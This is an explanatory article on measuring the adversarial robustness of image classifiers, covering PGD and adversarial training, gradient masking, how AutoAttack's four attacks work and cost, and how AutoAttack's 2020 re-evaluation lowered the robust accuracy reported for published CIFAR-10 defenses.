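# How models trained against projected gradient descent fared under AutoAttack and other attack ensembles

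## What is robust accuracy, and how is it measured by attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, which a network labels correctly until an attacker shifts its pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the changes that most increased a network's prediction error, and found adversarial examples for every network they studied.

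Researchers have since proposed many defenses, and other researchers have broken most of them. Adversarial training has lasted best. In this approach, the network learns from adversarial examples made during training, usually with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Defenses are hard to judge because they are tested by attacking them, and a weak attack makes a poor defense look good. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to address this problem in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, and ran it on about fifty published models.

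### What the attacker may do

A threat model is the set of changed inputs that the attacker may use. For image classifiers, this set usually contains every valid image within a distance ε of the original. The most common distance is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the customary budget as ε = 8/255. Some papers use 0.031, which is nearly the same. On the original scale, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each independently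 of the others. Each value has up to 17 whole-number options, which gives roughly 10^3,780 permitted images around one photograph.

The budget is a convention that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, took from earlier work, which aimed for changes too small to alter what the picture shows. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors flag the altered images almost perfectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, admit that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model that fails against such attackers will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That seems good enough for comparing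 defenses, but not for calling a deployed system safe.

The attacker also knows the model completely, including its weights. Researchers call this the white-box setting.

### A worst case that nobody can compute

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every one of the 10^3,780 points in the threat model.

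Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that for norm-bounded changes the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two alternatives. One can prove a lower bound, which is valid but often far below the true value, or attack the model to obtain an upper bound.

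The second route is to attack each test image, looking for a single adversarial example. If the attack finds one, the image is not robust, and anybody can check this by feeding the altered image to the model. If it finds none, the result is inconclusive, because the search may have missed one. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and possibly much higher.

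Carlini and Wagner showed that weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. The defense had made adversarial examples harder for the existing attacks to find without removing them.

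Accuracy on a finite test set may be too high or too low, but these errors even out on average. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an attack-based estimate of robust accuracy errs only in the model's favor. Reducing that error takes a better search for adversarial examples, not a larger test set.

Running several attacks is one way to search better, provided that one scores them image by image. Take five images that a model classifies correctly when nobody has touched them:

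| Image | Attack A | Attack B | A and B together | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | survives | broken | not robust |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken | not robust |
| 3 | survives | broken | broken | not robust |
| 4 | survives | survives | survives | not robust |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | robust |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Counting an image as broken when either attack breaks it gives 40%. A third attack could also break image 4, but it can't restore an image that another attack has broken, so adding attacks can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The figure can't fall below the true robust accuracy of 20%, because every image counted as broken has a real adversarial example. A second attack lowers the figure only if it breaks images that the first one missed. If B had broken images 1 and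 2, as A did, the figure would have stayed at 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring per image for this reason, though they note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure as the combination.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are variations on PGD. Starting from a point $x^{(0)}$ inside the threat model $S$, usually a random one, the attacker repeats the update

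$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is a loss that rises as the model does worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by η unless its gradient is exactly zero. The projection $P_S$ then returns any value outside the threat model's limits to the nearest limit. For example, if the original value is 120 and the budget is 8, a step of 2 from 127 gives 129, which the projection returns to 128. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) note in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that "ascent" would be more accurate, since the procedure raises the loss, but they keep the usual name.

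*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the forerunner of projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε.

PGD leaves several things for its user to decide:

- the step size η. Large steps overshoot, and very small ones may never get anywhere useful;
- the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it and checking that the attack gets no stronger;
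- the number of restarts, meaning further runs from other starting points, since one run may end on a poor local peak;
- the loss $L$.

A common attack recipe uses the sign of the gradient, the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about a tenth of ε. Gowal and colleagues found it sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year. Robust accuracy measured with this recipe is therefore a loose upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

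The loss needs a word of its own. What the attacker cares about is whether the model misclassifies the image, but that is a yes-or-no fact, and it has no useful slope to climb. The attacker therefore maximizes a smooth stand-in, a surrogate loss. Two are standard. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The margin loss, or CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

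$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. It is positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold between right and wrong predictions. Suppose that at one point a three-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point the true class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose the first point, even though the model classifies it correctly. This hardly matters for most models. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

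### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same search into a method of training. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ, from the set $S$ of permitted changes, that maximizes the loss for fixed network weights θ. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the average worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted attack would work. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer uses PGD to approximate the solution. At each training step, PGD finds new adversarial examples against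 the current weights, and the network learns from them.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random start, within a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. All three figures are upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative.

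A network could do well in this training by making adversarial examples hard for the seven-step search to find, without becoming robust.

### Gradient masking, and evaluation before 2020

That failure is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so attacks that follow the gradient, such as PGD, can't find them, however close they are.

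*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and a way around the problem. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, attacks the substitute, whose gradients are intact, and then uses the altered images on the target. Images made this way fooled distilled networks that had resisted the one-step method when it was applied to them directly.

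Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common masking was. They examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), which makes the input change in steps and leaves no usable gradient. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, kept the real encoding for predictions, and reduced accuracy to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported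 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than that, and they explain the difference by saying that the network had trained against an attack too weak to improve its robustness much.

The two defenses that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robust accuracy claimed for either. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47%. Uesato and colleagues independently found much the same using gradient-free attacks, which reduced the accuracy of several defenses to nearly zero but barely lowered that of the PGD-trained network.

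Carlini and colleagues responded with a set of guidelines. They told authors to state a threat model, check that their attacks had converged, try at least one gradient-free attack, and, most importantly, design an adaptive attack, which is built against the particular defense by someone who knows how it works. They also warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass every item.

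Croce and Hein observed a year later that even papers trying to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defenses poorly. They blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that didn't need retuning for each defense, and proposed AutoAttack as one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' released model from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of another defense from a reported 31.4% to zero. They used the same attacks, settings and budget of 8/255 on both models.

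## How does AutoAttack work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, called Auto-PGD or APGD, and they differ in the loss they maximize. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, use quite different methods to search for adversarial examples. Croce and Hein combined dissimilar attacks because they had seen models on which one attack failed badly while another worked, and because two attacks with similar scores can fool a model on different images.

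| Order | Attack | What it uses | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD on the cross-entropy loss | gradients | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| 2 | Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 4 | Square Attack | logits only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The budget stays the same for every model and dataset. The user supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and ε.

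AutoAttack passes an image to the next attack only if the model still classifies it correctly. An image that is easy to break may take a hundred iterations, while a robust one goes through all four attacks. The order of the attacks therefore affects the running time but has little effect on the score, since an image counts as broken whichever attack breaks it.

### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

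The best step size for PGD varies from model to model, but PGD usually keeps the same step size for the whole run, regardless of how many iterations remain or whether the loss is still rising. APGD starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

Each update starts with an ordinary PGD step to a trial point $u^{(k+1)}$. APGD then goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move:

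$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The added quarter is called momentum, and it steadies the search while the steps are long. Take a pixel value that was originally 120, so that it may range from 112 to 128. Suppose that the last update moved it from 114 to 118, that the step size is 16 and that the gradient is positive. A plain PGD step would reach 134, which the projection returns to 128. APGD moves the value by 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, to 126.5. (Attacks of this kind treat pixel values as continuous.)

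The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. The first update has no momentum, so it moves each pixel value to one of its two limits regardless of the starting point, unless the gradient for that value is exactly zero.

Steps of this length cover a lot of ground but are too coarse to settle on a peak. At certain checkpoints, APGD therefore halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

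- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects runs that cycle without making progress. A run might increase the loss for three updates, lose that gain on the fourth, and repeat this indefinitely while still passing the 75% test.

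Whenever APGD halves the step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search near the best point found.

The checkpoints come closer together as the run goes on. Croce and Hein set the intervals between them as fractions of the total number of iterations. With $s_j$ for the length of the $j$-th interval, the first is $s_1 = 0.22$, and the rest follow from

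$$s_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\; s_j - 0.03)$$

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the last by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the step size passes the 75% test if at least 17 of the 22 updates raised the loss. Halving the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints reduces it from 2ε to ε/64. With the usual ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, this is a reduction from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

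The checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so a larger budget lengthens the early phase of long steps. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. On four adversarially trained models, two for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST (handwritten digits), Croce and Hein found that a larger budget made the loss rise more slowly but end higher. PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early at a lower loss, for all seven step sizes they tried.

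### How much APGD gains over PGD

In a broader comparison, Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on each of 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without the momentum that APGD uses. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The PGD averages below are for the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

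| Loss | Models where APGD beat all six versions of PGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

An average gain of one or two points is modest. The counts in the second column are more impressive because they compare APGD with the PGD version that worked best on each model, and someone evaluating a new defense doesn't know in advance which version that will be.

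A poor step size weakens PGD much more on some models than on others. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy PGD without momentum left accuracies of 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46% at the three step sizes, and APGD left 44.56%. On a model that Shafahi and colleagues had trained with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, PGD left 44.45%, 45.60% and 48.83%, and APGD left 43.30%. Using the worst of the three step sizes instead of the best would have added more than four points to the second model's apparent robustness.

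APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on defenses where a very large step of 2ε worked best. On Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering defense, for example, cross-entropy PGD reduced accuracy to 67.38% with steps of ε/10 and to 57.31% with steps of 2ε, while APGD reduced it to 62.03%. Croce and Hein think that such defenses distort the loss so much that following its slope closely is of little use, and that PGD with a huge step does better because it amounts to a random search with some guidance. This is a weakness of the step-size rule, but other attacks in the ensemble reduced the accuracy of these defenses much further.

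### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The choice of loss can also matter more than the choice of step size. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by about four and a half points for both PGD and APGD. Well over half of that difference came from two models on which the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how this can happen. With $p_i$ for the probability that the model assigns to class $i$, it is

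$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability, and these probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$.

As the model becomes certain of the true class, $p_y$ approaches 1 and every other $p_i$ approaches 0, so every term in the gradient shrinks. A model can become more certain without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying all its logits by 100 pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing its prediction on any image.

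Take a model with four classes and logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the true class first:

| Logits | Margin loss | DLR loss | $1 - p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | −1 | −1/3 | 0.30 |
| 40, 30, 10, 0 | −10 | −1/3 | 0.000045 |
| 400, 300, 100, 0 | −100 | −1/3 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to zero. Most networks run in single precision, which represents numbers reliably only down to about 10⁻³⁸. In the last row, even the runner-up's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it typically rounds to zero, as do the probabilities of the classes below it. The whole gradient is then zero, and because its sign is also zero, the attack doesn't move.

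The gradient of the margin loss contains no such probabilities, so the loss still works in this example. However, its value changes with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail too. They wanted a loss that, like the prediction, stays the same when all the logits are shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number.

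The margin loss is a difference between two logits, so an added constant already cancels out. Dividing by another difference between logits cancels the multiplication too. The result is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is (3 − 4)/(4 − 1) = −1/3 in the example and (300 − 400)/(400 − 100) = −1/3 in the last row.

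The loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so it runs from −1 to 0 while the model is right and turns positive when it is wrong. If the denominator used the second-highest logit instead, it would equal the gap in the numerator for any correctly classified image, and the loss would be a constant −1 with no gradient for the attack to follow. The loss is also higher when the second-highest logit is well above the third, which favors points where a single rival class is close to overtaking the true class.

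Cross-entropy is sometimes a stronger loss than DLR. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, APGD reduced accuracy to 46.0% with DLR and 44.6% with cross-entropy. DLR's advantage is that it trails by less when it is the weaker loss. When Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each model, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

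### Why the attacks aim at particular classes

AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which compares the true class with one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the old denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third, because the numerator and denominator would be the same gap. The new denominator avoids this by using the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. In the example with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0, the three possible targets have losses of −0.29, −0.86 and −1.14. Each loss turns positive once the target's logit exceeds the true class's.

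APGD runs on this loss nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Gowal and colleagues had used the same method in an earlier attack called MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks largely because they worked better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 models. Robust accuracy fell from 46.03% to 44.28% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, and by more than 12 points for one defense. The targeted attack also ran for more iterations, with 900 across nine target classes against 500 across five restarts for the untargeted attack. The extra iterations may explain some of the smaller gains, but a gap of 12 points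 seems too large for that. On MNIST the untargeted form usually did better, though Square Attack outdid both.

AutoAttack leaves the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that form was already widely used and gave the best results against models with a random component.

### FAB: the nearest misclassified image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the misclassified image closest to the original, whereas APGD searches for any misclassified image within a fixed distance ε. Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* so that a single run would give a model's robust accuracy at every ε. AutoAttack counts FAB as successful on an image if the change it finds is no larger than the ε being tested.

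FAB works by treating the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one class to another, as if it were flat. In its targeted form, one iteration goes as follows:

1. It computes the gap between the target's logit and the true class's logit at the current image, together with the gradient of that gap. If the gap kept changing at this rate, the boundary would be a flat surface at an ℓ∞ distance of

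$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all pixel values.

2. It finds the closest valid image on this flat surface twice, once measured from the current image and once from the original.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly past the surface. On CIFAR-10 the original's share is at most 10%, and the overshoot is 5%.
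4. If the model misclassifies the new image, FAB records it when it is the closest one so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and starts the next iteration from there.

After the last iteration, FAB takes three more search steps on the line between its best image and the original to look for a point closer to the original that still changes the prediction.

Suppose the gap between the logits is 1 and the absolute values of the entries in its gradient add up to 50. The flat boundary is then 0.02 away, or about 5/255, which is inside the usual budget of 8/255. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the gap to 100 and the sum to 5,000, so the distance is still 0.02. The scale of the logits therefore doesn't affect FAB. FAB also doesn't need a preset step size, because the estimated distance determines how far it moves.

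An older attack, DeepFool, also treats the boundary as flat, but it stops at the first misclassified image it reaches. FAB's pull toward the original image and its steps back let it follow the boundary inward and find smaller changes.

In ℓ∞ tests, FAB and PGD were about equally strong. Over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, with a hundred restarts, the average robust accuracy was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under cross-entropy PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten restarts, PGD was stronger, lowering accuracy to 26.9% compared with 27.8% for FAB. On these figures, the case for including FAB rests more on its different search method than on its strength.

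The untargeted form of FAB considers the boundaries with all the other classes at every iteration and moves toward the nearest. This requires a separate gradient for each class's logit, so time and memory grow with the number of classes, which is manageable for ten classes but prohibitive for a thousand. The targeted form needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, which gave Croce and Hein a practical reason to prefer it. It also reduced accuracy more than the untargeted form on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, but mostly did worse on MNIST.

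### Square Attack: a search without gradients

Unlike APGD and FAB, which both depend on useful gradients, Square Attack uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds the attack on random search, one of the simplest optimization methods, which makes a random change, keeps it if the objective improves, and otherwise discards it. The attacker needs to see only the model's scores for each class.

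The search starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe randomly raises or lowers each of the three color channels by ε. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially sensitive to this pattern. The stripes alone fooled one standard ImageNet network on at least half of the images where the attack eventually succeeded.

Each later query changes one square patch at a random position. For each color channel, the attack adds either +2ε or −2ε to the whole patch. The projection then leaves every value in the patch at its upper or lower limit. The attack keeps the new patch if it raises the margin loss, and it stops once the model misclassifies the image.

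The patches shrink over time, like the step size in APGD, but on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack starts with patches that cover 80% of the image and halves that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, the patches go from 29 by 29 pixels to 4 by 4.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the choice of squares by the shape of the filters, which respond most strongly when the change covers their whole window. A 4-by-4 patch contains four 3-by-3 windows, while a 2-by-8 patch, which changes as many pixels, contains none.

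Fooling a standard ImageNet network at ε = 0.05 took an average of 401 queries when the attack changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. Grouping the pixels into squares cut the average to 153, and giving each color channel a single sign across the square cut it to 73. Replacing the initial stripes with random noise raised it to 91.

Square Attack uses random search, which is much less effective than following a good gradient but still works when the gradient is misleading. The Square Attack paper tested it on a CIFAR-10 model defended by logit squeezing, which earlier researchers had broken only with many PGD restarts. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the model's accuracy fell to 27.0% under a single run of PGD and 1.7% under a hundred restarts. One run of Square Attack, limited to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 7.2%. AutoAttack allows only 5,000 queries, so its version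 of Square Attack is weaker.

### Models that need a different setup

The standard ensemble is designed for models that always produce the same output for the same image. Croce and Hein changed the procedure for defenses that deliberately add randomness. APGD averages 20 gradient computations at each point and uses untargeted losses. Square Attack accepts a patch only if it helps on average over 20 queries, and it runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. They dropped FAB because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness in the model can undo the misclassification.

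Other designs need to be tested with attacks that AutoAttack does not include. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier whose internal reference points can jump abruptly when the image changes slightly. It evaluates the classifier with AutoAttack and with attacks through substitute models that have usable gradients, because a naive test would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

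### What a full run costs

AutoAttack makes about 9,700 passes through the network for an image that survives all four attacks, and nearly 80% of them come after APGD has finished. APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so its cross-entropy run takes 200 passes and its nine targeted runs take 1,800. FAB needs three passes per iteration, or about 2,700 in all. Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

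The published log of one run shows what that buys. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, studied which features of a network's architecture make adversarial training work better. They used ten-step PGD for quick comparisons between designs and AutoAttack for the final models. One of these was a large CIFAR-10 network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The group's repository, Polo Club of Data Science's *robust-principles*, includes the complete AutoAttack log for the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. Converted from percentages and cumulative seconds, it reads:

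| Stage | Images still classified correctly | Newly broken | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9,327 (93.27%) | | |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 7,390 (73.90%) | 1,937 | 30 minutes |
| Targeted APGD | 7,108 (71.08%) | 282 | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Targeted FAB | 7,107 (71.07%) | 1 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Square Attack | 7,107 (71.07%) | 0 | 13 hours 11 minutes |

The first attack accounted for most of the images AutoAttack broke and took about 2% of the total time. Targeted APGD then broke 282 of the remaining images, which lowered robust accuracy by 2.82 points. We can't tell from the log how much of this drop came from the new loss, from targeting particular classes or from having nine runs instead of one.

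FAB and Square Attack then took about 19.5 of the run's 23.5 hours and fooled the model on one more image between them, which lowered its robust accuracy from 71.08% to 71.07%.

The project page for *Robust Principles* also reports 75.29% accuracy for the same model under 20-step PGD. RobustBench lists 71.07% as both the model's AutoAttack score and its lowest known robust accuracy, so the PGD figure overstates robust accuracy by at least 4.2 points. APGD on cross-entropy accounts for 1.4 points of the difference between the two scores, targeted APGD for 2.8, and the other two attacks for 0.01.

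A later study, *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025), found much the same on three other adversarially trained models. The researchers ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the results after each stage. Targeted APGD raised the share of images successfully attacked by 1 to 4 percentage points, and FAB and Square Attack together added at most two images. On the largest convolutional network of the three, with ε = 8/255, the two APGD attacks took about 9 minutes, while the whole ensemble took about 41 and gave the same result.

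Unlike the first three, the fourth model used a defense that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, which makes its gradients unreliable. In a typical configuration, the APGD attacks broke 75.6% of the images, FAB broke no others, and Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%. Evaluating with APGD alone would have overstated this model's robust accuracy by nearly 11 points.

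Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full ensemble for models suspected of masking gradients. This would save most of the computing time, and for a model like Peng's the result would be almost as accurate. But the evaluator has to know whether a model masks its gradients, and developers of defenses have often been wrong about that. AutoAttack's fixed recipe was meant to remove the need for that judgment. A reasonable compromise is to use APGD while developing a model and the full ensemble for published results.

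## What did the 2020 re-evaluation of published defenses find?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image, and added nine evaluations of models with a random component. The defenses came from 35 papers, mostly from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. The original researchers had made 42 of the 49 deterministic models public. Croce and Hein obtained four more from the researchers directly and retrained the other three from published code.

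Forty-three of these models defend against ℓ∞ changes. The other six defend against ℓ2 changes, which are limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Croce and Hein tested each model at the ε used in its own paper. They attacked all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and MNIST, but only 1,000 images from ImageNet.

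The sample omits the defenses of several researchers who did not reply to requests or could not supply a model. Those defenses seem unlikely to have done better than the rest.

### The overall result

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The drops, in percentage points, were distributed as follows:

| Drop | Models |
|---|---|
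| Under 1 point, including one tiny rise | 5 |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Over 30 points | 8 |

The models fall into two fairly distinct clusters. Thirty-six lost less than 10 points, with a median loss of just under 3. Most of the other 13 lost more than 20. Only two models lost between 7 and 15 points.

The published figures contain two slips, neither of which affects the counts of 13 and 8 for the large drops. Croce and Hein give one exception to the general fall in their abstract and results but two in their introduction, where they also describe five restarts per attack. The introduction probably describes an older version of the ensemble, since *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the project's code repository, records a switch to targeted attacks in August 2020. They also print a drop of 2.42 points for one MNIST model whose two accuracies,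 93.88% and 92.83%, differ by 1.05 points.

The paper's text also undercounts the models for which APGD on cross-entropy produced a lower figure than the published one. It gives 21 of the 49 models, but the paper's tables show 30. A better choice of step size, with the usual loss and a single run, was therefore enough to lower most of the published figures. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss lowered 45 of them.

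### The two groups side by side

The table below compares CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. The first group contains PGD-trained models and close variants. One comes from *robustness*, a software library by Engstrom and colleagues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ordinary PGD training but stopped it early. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. Three other teams used extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained their network on other images. Carmon and colleagues added images without human labels, as did Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019).

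The second group is a selection of the defenses that lost more than 10 points.

| Model | Unaltered images | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD-trained models and close variants** | | | | |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% | 0.27 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | 2.48 |
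| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% | 4.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| **Defenses with large drops** | | | | |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Bilateral training, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
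| Bilateral training, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), without adversarial training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.40 |

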